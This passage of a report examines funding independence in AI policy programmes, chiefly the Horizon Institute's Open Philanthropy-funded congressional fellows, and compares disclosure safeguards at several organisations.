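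The associates may have conflicts too, because most presumably keep their main jobs. An auditor whose firm hopes to sell services to AI companies might sincerely recommend outside audits. Readers would want to know where she works, but two of the summer papers don't list their associates' employers.

### The Horizon fellows in Washington

The best-known dispute about independence concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellowship places technical experts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico reported on the links between Horizon's fellows and Open Philanthropy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) says that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Three senators who led work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows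 in their office. A fellow working for Senator Richard Blumenthal had come straight from OpenAI.

Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* adds that Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because, as Lazzaro explains, a 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in government.

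Horizon's reply appears in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published about two years later. Horizon said it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and that the host organisation directs each fellow's work. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Someone close to Horizon said the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

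The complaint had changed by then, and the Examiner connected fellows to export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying these chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to help write laws on AI.

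The two articles describe almost opposite dangers. In 2023 critics feared that the fellows would help AI companies avoid regulation, but the policy at issue in 2025 would restrict sales by Nvidia, one of the industry's largest companies. Neither article shows that a fellow changed a law at a funder's request. However, such influence would be hard to detect, because a fellow's advice to a senator is usually private and a fellow who shares the funder's views wouldn't need instructions.

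Horizon's funding comes from more sources than in its first year, when Open Philanthropy provided $2.9 million. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on American tax filings, counts $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. The National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation together gave another $14 million. Both pass on money from donors whom these totals don't identify, so the figures don't show how varied Horizon's original donors are.

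Horizon's defenders also argue that government needs the help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says that fewer than 1% of people who complete a doctorate in AI enter government, where hiring is slow and pay is low. This is a good argument for outside fellows, but it doesn't justify letting one foundation supply so much of the money, because a fund with many contributors, or with public money, could pay the same people.

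This kind of risk is smaller at the Taskforce, because its associates write papers that anyone can criticise and have no stipend to lose. It would rise if an associate who worked in government used the project's conclusions there without mentioning who had advised the team.

### Which safeguards help?

| Organisation | What it states publicly | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Its main funders and board members, and its first audit, of the 2024 accounts | How much each funder gave, and its rules on conflicts of interest |
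| Horizon | No policy positions or ideological screening, and hosts direct fellows' work | How it would detect or handle pressure from a donor |
| Arcadia Impact | Each project's expert and the expert's employer, before people apply | Whether an expert can block or change a paper |
| Good Ancestors | Fellows' papers don't necessarily reflect its recommendations | How much it influenced the choice of topics |

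Disclosing funding takes little effort and lets readers take it into account when they judge a paper. It doesn't remove the funder's influence, though, and readers rarely know how much to discount a conclusion because of who paid for it. Disclosing the amounts would help, because a think tank that gets 10% of its money from one funder can afford to lose that grant, while one that gets 80% probably can't.

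Authors' control over their conclusions is a stronger protection, especially if they also choose the question, as GovAI's fellows do. Taskforce associates may be free to conclude that a weak treaty is harmful, but if they think the treaty is unlikely to matter, they can't decide to study something else.

The experts for the six summer 2026 projects came from six organisations, including a government institute, two universities and an advocacy group. Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, advised on how safety reviews can build shared understanding of a system. Drawing experts from different organisations protects the Taskforce as a whole from promoting one organisation's views. It protects any single paper less, because each team has only one expert.

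Programmes can also reply that they have few other sources of money. BASE raised far less than it had planned to spend, and charging participants would exclude people with low incomes. Taking money from AI companies would be worse for a programme that studies how to regulate them. The lack of alternatives explains why programmes accept the dependence, and it is a fair answer to the suggestion that they simply refuse the grants. It also makes the other safeguards more important, since a programme with no alternative funder can't easily resist pressure from the one it has.

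A short statement in each Taskforce paper would deal with much of this by naming the programme's funders, the employers of everyone on the team and anyone who had to approve the text. The team could also ask someone from an organisation with opposing interests to read the draft. On the treaty project, a chipmaker's lawyer would probably object to different passages than a campaigner would.
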